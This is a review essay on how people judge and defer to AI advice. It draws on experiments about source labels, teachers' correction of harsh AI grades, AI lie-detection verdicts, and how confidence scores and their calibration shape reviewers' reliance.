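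Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model, a decision tree trained on 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta AI had developed an "advanced" neural network, trained on 63 million news articles and then adapted using over 100 interview transcripts. Students who read about Meta's model moved their ratings significantly further toward the system's. Judging by the published ranks, a random student from that group would shift more than one from the other group about 76% of the time. The Meta group also agreed more with the written feedback and was more willing to use it in future interviews. Reported trust didn't differ significantly, but with 21 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

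The descriptions varied the developer, the type of model, the amount of data and the words "basic" and "advanced" together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The student's model was not clearly at a disadvantage in interview data, the most relevant kind. The participating students may have responded to Meta's name or to the word "advanced". The experiment also had no independent measure of how anxious an answer was, so it is unclear whether moving toward the system's rating was a mistake.

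Describing an algorithm as learning can also increase its use, according to *Preventing algorithm aversion*, which reports five experiments on financial and health tasks with 1,167 participants who were paid for performance. Use of the algorithm labeled as learning also grew more than use of an unlabeled one once the accuracy of its advice had risen past a certain point.

### Reputation and memory

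*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) varied both the kind of source and its reputation. Participants studied pictures of household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions such as whether the kettle was black or gray. On some questions they saw an answer from a partner, either an image-recognition AI or another person. In the first experiment, 100 participants each worked with one partner that was supposedly right six times out of ten and another that was supposedly right eight times out of ten. All the partners were actually right half the time.

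Allan and colleagues measured how much participants followed a partner by comparing their accuracy after right and wrong suggestions. A bigger gap meant they followed the partner more. Participants followed the partner with the better reputation more, and reputation had about the same effect whether the partner was an AI or a person. Every partner was guessing, so participants who remembered anything about the scene lost accuracy by deferring. Participants working with the better-reputed partner also did slightly worse on questions without a suggestion. Allan and colleagues think they may have been making less effort.

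Allan and colleagues found that participants who worked with the AI rated their own memory as less reliable, relative to their partner's, than participants who worked with a person did. Yet the AI's and the person's suggestions were equally accurate and influenced participants' answers in the same way. The difference in ratings was smaller in a second experiment, where each suggestion came with its own stated likelihood, and absent in a third, where those likelihoods matched the partner's actual accuracy. People may rely on general beliefs about AI mainly when they have no more specific information.

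### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

A specialist title should suggest competence in a particular field. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a July 2025 study of 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice about cholesterol, chest discomfort and egg freezing. The adviser was described as a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. Participants only gave ratings and did not have to act on the advice.

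| Average rating | Nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover only the cholesterol and chest-discomfort conversations. The human nurse scored highest on every measure, but all three sources scored above the midpoint of the scale for competence and benevolence. The specialist title made no significant difference. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from being familiar, while the AI nurse was new to everyone. Each participant also saw only one source, so none could compare the specialist with a general-purpose system. The contrast between the two AI descriptions was weaker than the one between a student's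 "basic" model and Meta's "advanced" one, which may explain why only the latter had an effect.

It isn't clear from the separate scales why people preferred the nurse, because ratings of competence and benevolence both fell when the source was an AI, and either could have lowered the credibility of the advice. Participants who were skeptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18. Landrum and colleagues point out that AI systems, unlike nurses, don't belong to a visible profession with its own hierarchy and regulators. Some people may see that as a lack of accountability, and others as independence from institutions they distrust.

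The experiment also varied the advice. Advice that fitted common expectations was rated 0.34 points more credible than accurate advice that went against them. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content mattered more than the source. This holds for judgments of whether the patient should take the advice. For credibility, however, the nurse was rated 0.32 and 0.40 points higher than the two AIs, differences about as large as the effect of content.

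Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't identify the source, and Chu and colleagues made participants pass a quiz on the description. Descriptions probably have less effect in everyday use, where many people won't read them.

### When readers can check the argument

A credible source might matter less when people can judge the content for themselves. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with comments on news articles. The 505 participants read a short introduction to logical fallacies, then rated the logic of 32 comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy. For example, readers needed no outside knowledge to find the flaw in a comment arguing that people in Nepal should stick with tradition because fear of snakes had long kept them alive.

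Each participant saw either no label or the same label on every comment: "written by human", "written by AI", human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance. The label had little effect on sound comments, which scored 3.84 on average. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label. The mixed labels had about the same effect as the label for whichever one was assisted, human or AI. Participants therefore rated sound comments about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones under the AI label, but only about 0.5 points higher under the human label.

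The label was the same for every comment, but it may have affected how well people found the flaws by changing how carefully they read. Participants whose label gave a human the leading role finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the others. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the faster group relied more on quick impressions. If so, the human label made people less careful, since the AI label produced almost the same ratings as no label. It would be good to repeat the study with a task where participants have to accept or reject a recommendation, because the effect is surprisingly large for a few words above a comment and concerns ratings, not decisions.

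An AI label can distort people's judgement. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated posts on topics such as food safety and heart health. Labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. Unlike the logical flaws, factual errors like these are hard to find from the text alone, so readers had more reason to rely on the label.

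### Weighing the mixed results

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* is a meta-analysis of more than 160 experiments with over 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer humans. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each context for the AI's perceived capability and the need for personalization, and the results fitted the proposal. For example, people typically prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales. However, the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and tasks that seem to need personal treatment may differ from the others in many ways.

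The proposal explains much of the disagreement. People plausibly expect an algorithm to guess weights better than a random participant, and a nurse to be better suited than a chatbot to helping a worried patient. Gaube and colleagues told physicians that the AI and the radiologist were equally good, and labelling advice as coming from one or the other made no clear difference to diagnoses. The proposal fits the dating task less well, because people gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting romantic attraction.

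The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a different meta-analysis, in which people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources, but people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. Similarly, the larger meta-analysis found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behavior. But Gaube and colleagues found the reverse among radiologists, who rated the AI's advice lower but were no less likely to follow it.

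The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Someone choosing their own health plan has a larger personal stake than a reviewer assessing strangers' loan applications, so results from consumers may overstate how much a reviewer would resist an AI.

A label that identifies the source only as human or AI, without describing its competence, may not matter much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from an experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which laypeople stated a belief, received advice and stated their belief again. They revised their beliefs to a similar extent whether the advice was labeled as human or AI. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans read policy messages that were labeled as AI-generated, labeled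 as human-written or unlabeled. It also suggests that the label may make no difference.

Accountability remains the least understood part of source credibility, because none of these experiments varied it separately. A direct test would give two groups the same description of an AI, including its stated accuracy, and tell only one group that a named person or company must answer for its mistakes.

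## Why the direction of the error matters

The experiments described so far mostly ignore the direction of an error. An exam mark can be too low or too high, and a risk score too severe or too mild, and reviewers may correct one kind of error more readily than the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece by varying the direction of an error and its supposed source.

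### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw one student's work in their own subject, along with a mark of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was, so the 5 was three points off in both. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

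Goulas and colleagues call their outcome the grading fairness gap:

Grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0. Dividing the average gap by 3 gives the approximate share of the error that remained.

| Version | Supposed source of the 5 | Average gap | Share of the error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
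| Harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

In the harsh version, teachers left significantly more of the error in place when they thought an AI had made it, but in the lenient version the label made no significant difference.

Teachers left more of the error uncorrected in the lenient version under both labels. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", which is true when comparing the two labels. They also write that teachers fully closed the gap when the AI was too generous, but an average gap of 1.81 points remained.

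The shares are approximate because a teacher who overcorrected the harsh mark to 9 was also 1 point away from the fair mark. (The results held when Goulas and colleagues left out marks beyond the fair one.) Some of the remaining error may also have had nothing to do with the recommended 5. Some teachers might have given a weak student 3 or 4 anyway, out of kindness or as credit for effort, and the study can't rule this out because every group saw a recommendation. This uncertainty affects the comparison between the harsh and lenient versions, but not the comparison between labels within a version.

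An average gap also can't show whether more teachers kept the AI's mark of 5 or whether teachers in general raised it by slightly less. Because the checklist made the error easy to find, the experiment tests willingness to overrule a mark more than the ability to spot a mistake. Teachers' only stake in the outcome was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

### Where the 22% comes from

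Goulas and colleagues report that the gap in the harsh version was 22% larger under the AI label. The averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, which is about 14% of 1.38. The 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and field and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points:

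0.30 ÷ 1.38 = 22%

With adjustments for county and field alone, the difference is 0.26 points, or 19%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike only on average, so adjusting for chance differences between them can change the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 0.10 to 0.50 points, which includes the raw 0.20. When the mark came from a colleague, 46% of the error remained, so the label left roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more.

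The evidence that the label matters only for harsh marks is weaker. In the lenient version the adjusted difference was −0.11 points, but the interval, −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, they differ by 0.41, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.96. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyze both versions together. Their analysis is the better test because teachers from the same counties took part in both versions, so the estimates may not be independent. Still, a replication of the asymmetry would be useful.

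It is also unclear when the researchers decided to compare the two directions. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned two groups with 600 teachers in total in the trial's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, and did not mention harsh and lenient versions. Part of the entry is private, so they may have planned the comparison there.

### Which teachers deferred most

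Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label on harsh marks separately for several groups of teachers. It was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

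The results don't establish that young, educated and technically confident teachers are the worst at checking an AI, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups don't differ significantly from each other. Goulas and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise caution. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes people better at checking it. In the lenient version, the label had no significant effect in any group.

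### What teachers thought of the grader

After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark on scales from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the proposed step is that the AI label changes how able the grader seems, which in turn changes how much of the error teachers leave in place:

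Indirect effect = effect of the AI label on the rating × change in the gap per point of rating

In the harsh version, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.218 points, or 73% of the adjusted difference of 0.30. The indirect effect through perceived responsibility was 0.143 points, or 48%. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because the AI seemed competent and accountable.

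That conclusion conflicts with another of their results. They write that the AI label went with higher perceived ability in the harsh version, but also that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions. The indirect effect is the product of two factors, the label's effect on ability ratings and the relationship between those ratings and the gaps teachers left. Since the product is positive, both factors must have the same sign. If the label raised the ratings, teachers who thought more of the grader left larger gaps, as the explanation requires. If the label lowered the ratings, teachers who thought more of the grader left smaller gaps, and perceived competence can't explain the deference. The main article prints only the product. Adjusting for teachers' backgrounds could turn a lower rating into a higher one, but random assignment makes that unlikely.

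Megalokonomou said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, but still deferred to its harsh marks. This account matches the lower ratings and weakens the explanation that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it was competent.

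The analysis would be hard to interpret even without this contradiction. Teachers rated the grader after they had marked the work, so someone who had left the 5 in place had a reason to call the grader competent. (This order did keep the questions from influencing the marks.) The shares for ability and responsibility also add up to more than 100%, so they overlap. Teachers who considered a grader able usually considered it responsible too, and the analysis can't separate the two. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The experiment shows that the label changed how teachers treated a harsh mark, but it doesn't show why.

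A better test would change what teachers believe about the AI and then observe their marks. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos registered a follow-up in October 2025 on whether contextual and explanatory cues help teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones.

The teachers' general views of AI fit poorly with their behaviour. On the same scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for how ethically acceptable they found the practice. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is misleading because the teachers reported less trust in the AI than in a colleague, and they left more of the AI's error than the colleague's in place only when the mark was too harsh.

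### When an AI accuses someone of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025) seems to show the opposite. In this experiment, 373 people each read ten short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half the accounts contained lies. A slider running from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth" showed an AI's verdict, and participants gave their own answer on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and made up the verdicts so that the share of correct ones matched the stated figure.

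Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). When the AI's verdict was "lie", their answers were on average 17 points closer to the truthful end than the verdict if the AI was 89% accurate, and 22 points closer if it was 54% accurate. When the verdict was "truth", their answers were only 3 and 8 points closer to the "lie" end, respectively. The higher accuracy figure therefore made people stay closer to both kinds of verdict, but they still discounted "lie" verdicts more.

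The largest deviations came when the AI was very confident that someone had lied, averaging 26 points for the more accurate AI and 40 for the less accurate one. Loconte and colleagues therefore describe people as rejecting confident accusations. But a large deviation can also come from someone who agrees with the AI but is less sure, because the AI's slider is close to 0 when it is nearly certain of a lie. We can estimate people's answers by adding the average deviation to the middle of each range of AI confidence.

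| AI's verdict | AI's position | Average answer with the 89% accurate AI | Average answer with the 54% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, nearly undecided | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 25.5 | 40 | 47 |
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 |
| Truth, nearly undecided | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 74.5 | 71 | 64 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | 80 | 72 |

People who used the more accurate AI became more suspicious as its accusations became more confident, and their average answer fell from 53 to 31. They only partly adopted the AI's judgment. Among people who used the 54% accurate AI, the average answer hardly changed, which is sensible because its verdicts were barely better than chance.

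People were still more reluctant to accept a verdict of "lie" than one of "truth" when the AI was equally confident in both. A very confident verdict from the AI is 45 points from the middle of the scale. With the 89% accurate AI, people's average answer was 30 points from the middle (about two thirds as far) when the verdict was "truth", but only 19 points (about two fifths as far) when it was "lie".

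This caution lowered their accuracy. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. It was 0.90 for the more accurate AI alone and 0.76 for the people it advised. If everyone had toned down every verdict by the same proportion, the order of the ratings and the score would have stayed the same. People must therefore have changed some verdicts much more than others, often in the wrong cases. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI alone 0.54, a difference that was not significant.

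Participants received no reward for correct answers. Loconte and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the 493 participants, nearly all for failing attention checks. When they included these people in the analysis, the stated accuracy no longer significantly changed the interaction between confidence and verdict, but the greater resistance to accusations remained.

### Different comparisons

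Goulas et al. found that teachers accepted more of a harsh judgement when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. In Loconte et al., people judging whether others were lying resisted an AI's accusations more than its verdicts of honesty. These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Loconte et al.'s participants never saw an accusation from a person and might have resisted that even more.

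The teachers' marks also allow a comparison between harsh and lenient advice from the same source. When the 5 came from an AI, 53% of the harsh error and 60% of the lenient error remained. When it came from a colleague, the figures were 46% and 64%. Teachers seem to have leaned towards generosity with both sources, as the people judging lies did. The AI label reduced the gap between these percentages from 18 points to about 8. This comparison is less reliable than the comparison between labels, because the student's work differed between the versions and nobody marked it without a recommendation.

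An explanation of these findings has to cover why people generally resist harsh judgements and why teachers resisted them less when they came from an AI.

### Harshness as a sign of competence

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict grader seems more competent. They cite 1983 work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, the title of which describes negative evaluators as "brilliant but cruel". The teachers' ratings don't fit this explanation. Across both labels, the average ability rating was 0.67 in the harsh version and 1.03 in the lenient one, and the averages for the other four qualities were also lower in the harsh version.

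Teachers thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI was about the same either way. Harshness therefore seems to have hurt the colleague's reputation without improving the AI's. A teacher might take a colleague's harsh mark as a sign of carelessness or dislike of the student, and correct it more firmly, but would find it harder to suspect an AI of dislike.

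Suspicion of the colleague's motives would explain why the label mattered only for harsh marks, but this is a guess that fits ratings collected after the fact. If suspicion were the main cause, the ratings of intent should have accounted for much of the effect, but in the harsh version their indirect effect was small and not significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea because the mediation analysis has problems.

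### The cost of a false accusation

People may also resist harsh judgements because they worry about hurting someone who doesn't deserve it. Accusations had no consequences in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, so any such worry must have come from habit. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) studied accusations with real consequences. Each of 2,040 participants judged one statement about someone's weekend plans and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. An accusation could cost the person who wrote the statement their bonus, whether or not they had lied.

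Participants knew that half the statements were lies, yet only 19% of those without an algorithm accused the writer of lying. Others received an unrequested prediction from an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. When it predicted a lie, 40% accused the writer. When it predicted the truth, 87% accepted the statement. A prediction of a lie therefore roughly doubled the accusation rate, but people still followed it less than half as often as a prediction of the truth.

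Some participants could instead buy a prediction for £0.05, and about three in ten asked for one. Of those who bought one and saw a prediction of "lie", 85% made the accusation. These buyers don't seem to have been much more inclined to accuse people to begin with. In another group, where the researchers withheld the prediction and refunded the money, those who had asked for it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest, and the difference was not significant. Choosing to consult the algorithm may make people more willing to act on it, or the people who choose to consult it may already have a higher opinion of it.

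The reluctance to accuse can be reasonable. By the earlier threshold formula, someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie should accuse only when the chance of a lie is above 67%. The algorithm's accusations were right 63% of the time, so such a person should have ignored them. Participants had no accuracy figure, but many behaved as if they had made this calculation. Ignoring a typical verdict from the 89% accurate AI would be justified only if a false accusation were about eight times as bad as a missed lie.

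Judges face the same trade-off. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compares a judge's pretrial decisions with the recommendations of a risk assessment system. The judge's decisions were better unless a bad outcome, such as a new crime, was considered much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. Whether a judge is wrong to be more lenient than the system recommends may therefore depend on how bad one considers each kind of error.

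Advice can also change how bad a mistake feels. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents an economic model in which a doctor may order a test mainly because missing a diagnosis would feel worse after an algorithm had recommended the test. Someone could similarly feel foolish for ignoring a warning of a lie, which would help explain why accusations became more common when the algorithm predicted a lie.

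Concern about unfair harm fits the teachers' general tendency to be generous, since a mark that is too low hurts the student while one that is too high may seem harmless. It doesn't explain why they corrected a colleague's harsh mark more than an AI's, because the harm to the student is the same. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may reduce an accuser's sense of accountability, and a teacher could likewise feel less responsible for a low mark that an AI had proposed. But a colleague's proposal could have the same effect, and teachers rated the colleague as more responsible than the AI.

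### Professional norms

Teachers have standards for marking that people judging strangers' anecdotes lack, and many of the teachers who took part believe that a fair mark takes account of a student's situation. Of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, three in four concerned moral or ethical limits, above all that an AI can't consider circumstances such as illness or a difficult family. Yet the teachers were less ready to raise a harsh mark from an AI than one from a colleague. Their belief should have made them more ready to raise the AI's mark, since a colleague might have known the student.

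Teachers also want to mark everyone by the same standard, and this norm could explain their behaviour instead. They may see a strict machine as consistent but a strict colleague as unfair. That would fit the stable ratings of the AI, but Goulas and colleagues didn't ask about it. However, the effect was largest among humanities teachers, who may find an apparently neutral standard more attractive because their marking usually leaves more room for personal judgement.

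Evidence from courts suggests that professionals do not consistently favor leniency or harshness. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reviews studies of tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In Virginia, one tool would have lengthened sentences for young people, but judges often departed from its recommendations, which avoided some of this harm. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and the tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Whether judges were harsher or more lenient than the algorithm depended on the defendant. An overall override rate would hide this, just as averaging harsh and lenient marks together would have hidden much of the AI label's effect on the teachers' decisions.

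None of these studies separates the three explanations. Doing so would require an experiment where a person and an AI with the same stated accuracy each give both accusations and favourable verdicts, and where the consequences of a false accusation vary in severity. If people resist accusations because of those consequences, more severe ones should increase resistance to both sources. If people mainly suspect the motives of a harsh human, they should resist the person's accusations more than the AI's even when a false accusation has no consequences.

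## Confidence shown for individual recommendations

Reviewers who have time to check only some recommendations can use confidence scores to start with the most doubtful ones, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't identify. This works only if wrong recommendations tend to have lower scores than right ones. Even scores that match a system's accuracy perfectly may not meet this condition.

### Calibration and discrimination

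A system's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its results, is separate from its discrimination, which is how much higher its confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose three systems each answer ten yes-or-no questions and get eight right.

| System | Confidence scores | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten answers | 0 points | 0.50 |
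| B | 100% on five answers, all right; 60% on the other five, of which three are right | 0 points | 0.81 |
| C | 99% on the eight right answers; 90% on the two wrong ones | 19 points | 1.00 |

System A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 80% confidence and is right eight times out of ten. But its scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check, and a reviewer who checks five will find one of the two errors on average. System B is just as accurate and well calibrated, and checking its five answers with 60% confidence finds both errors. System C is badly calibrated, since both of its answers with 90% confidence are wrong, but those are its two lowest scores, so a reviewer who checks the lowest two will find both errors.

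To calculate the calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and results:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers × |average confidence − share right|)

For system C, that is 0.8 × |99 − 100| + 0.2 × |90 − 0| = 18.8 points. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System B's eight right and two wrong answers form 16 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in ten pairs and equal confidence in six, so the AUC is (10 + 3) ÷ 16 = 0.81.

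Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUC values for language models answering factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also withhold 52% of the right ones. To get the same result by checking answers, a reviewer would have to check around 60 in every 100, and 39 of those would be right. At an AUC of 0.85, the share of right answers withheld is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

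### When people and AI find the same cases hard

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use confidence scores to decide when to follow an AI. In the study, 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. After twenty practice cases with feedback, they predicted forty more, answering first and then choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated and ranged from 50% to 100%.

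Participants who saw no confidence score followed the AI about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw one followed it much more often when confidence was above 80%. This also held in a version that hid the AI's answer, so that participants had to delegate the decision without seeing it. But the scores didn't make participants' final answers detectably more accurate.

The AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants working alone were right in 65%. The AI was more accurate than participants at every confidence level, though only slightly when its confidence was low. Under the switching rule, participants should therefore have followed the AI whenever they disagreed with it, regardless of its confidence.

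An example with invented numbers shows why sorting the cases made so little difference. Suppose the AI and the reviewer make errors independently within each confidence group. In 100 low-confidence cases, the AI is right 55 times and the reviewer 53 times. They disagree in about 50 cases, and the AI is right in 26 of those and the reviewer in 24, so it hardly matters whose answer the reviewer uses. In 100 high-confidence cases, the AI is right 95 times and the reviewer 85 times, but they disagree in only about 18. If seeing the confidence score leads the reviewer to switch to the AI's answer in 60% of those disagreements instead of 40%, the reviewer gains just two right answers.

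The score would be far more valuable to a reviewer who was right in 75 of the 100 low-confidence cases, because keeping their own answers there would yield 20 more right answers than following the AI. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling some participants they had done so. This made no significant difference to how often participants followed the AI, which was nearly as accurate without the information (83% instead of 84% in testing). The experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy, because each version had only nine participants.

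### Confidence next to an accuracy figure

Reviewers often have information about a system besides its confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin returned to the speed-dating task with 1,224 participants, who read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. Participants also saw a confidence score with every prediction. Some groups saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and others only those between 80% and 100%. After twenty predictions, participants learned that the model had got 55% or 95% of them right.

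Before the feedback, higher confidence scores made participants think individual predictions were more likely to be right, by about 7 percentage points in the groups whose model later had an observed accuracy of 55%. The confidence scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. In the same groups, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points. After the feedback, higher observed accuracy raised the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for higher stated accuracy, and confidence had no detectable effect.

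Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Participants also rated each prediction on the same 0-to-1 scale used for the confidence score, so they may have partly copied the number without believing it enough to act on it.

The design may also explain why the result differs from that of the income experiment. Each participant saw scores from only one fairly narrow band, so the scores worked much like a second overall figure. Someone who sees nothing below 80% has little reason to doubt some predictions more than others. The experiment shows that generally higher scores don't reliably make people follow a model more, but it provides little evidence about whether people respond to differences between cases.

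### After a confidently wrong answer

People who see the result of each case can learn how reliable a system's confidence scores are. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether each of sixty answers from a simulated question-answering system was right. Participants bet up to 10 cents on each judgment and then saw the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the confidence score was the main clue.

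One group saw informative confidence scores throughout. A second group saw ten informative scores, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then informative scores again. The five confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 to 5 cents and the share of correct decisions from 89% to 78%. A third group instead saw five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence, which reduced bets less. But after the misleading scores, the third group earned 4.2 cents per question, close to the second group's 4.0 and below the first group's 5.2.

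When the confident errors affected only mathematics or only trivia questions, bets fell on both kinds, by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind and 0.5 cents on the other. In a version with nine confident errors, participants' decisions improved from 72% to 84% correct later in the session, but their bets barely recovered.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system. However, participants could also bet 10 cents that the system was wrong, so the bets more directly show how sure people were that they could interpret its scores.

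The undisturbed group interpreted the confidence scores very well. Right answers had confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, which implies an AUC of about 0.96. Accepting every answer with at least 45% confidence would have been correct 91% of the time, barely better than the 89% that participants achieved. Every answer with 60% confidence was right, so the scores weren't calibrated in the strict sense, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. Participants seem to have learned from the results what the scores meant. Real systems' scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well, so their users would find them harder to interpret.

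### Scores that are too high or too low

A reviewer who never learns the results must either accept the AI's confidence scores as shown or guess how far to discount them. Suppose the reviewer is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of case and follows the AI whenever its confidence is above 70%. The table shows what happens if the scores are wrong.

| AI's confidence | AI's actual accuracy | What the reviewer does | Reviewer's accuracy | Best possible with the true figure |
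|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Follows the AI | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 90% | Keeps own answer | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | Follows the AI | 80% | 80% |

Overconfidence leads the reviewer to accept errors they would have avoided alone, and underconfidence leads them to reject help they needed. In the last row the score is 15 points too high but does no harm, because the AI is still more accurate than the reviewer. The same score would mislead an expert who was right 90% of the time. (People may also discount scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as they did with confident accusations of lying.)

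Miscalibration is hard to notice even with feedback. Suppose an AI is right in only 75% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. In ten such cases the reviewer might see three errors, but a calibrated system would make three or more about 7% of the time. Ten errors in forty cases would be much stronger evidence, since a calibrated system would make ten or more only about 0.5% of the time. The reviewer would need a separate record for each level of confidence, but most people probably remember only a few striking mistakes.

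Inaccurate confidence scores can also help. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues, who found that people and AI performed better together when the AI's scores were uncalibrated. One possible reason is that exaggerated confidence offsets people's tendency to stick to their first answer. But Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't examine how people react over time, and users may stop believing the scores after catching a few confident errors.

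### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots can express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. Everyone could search the web. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

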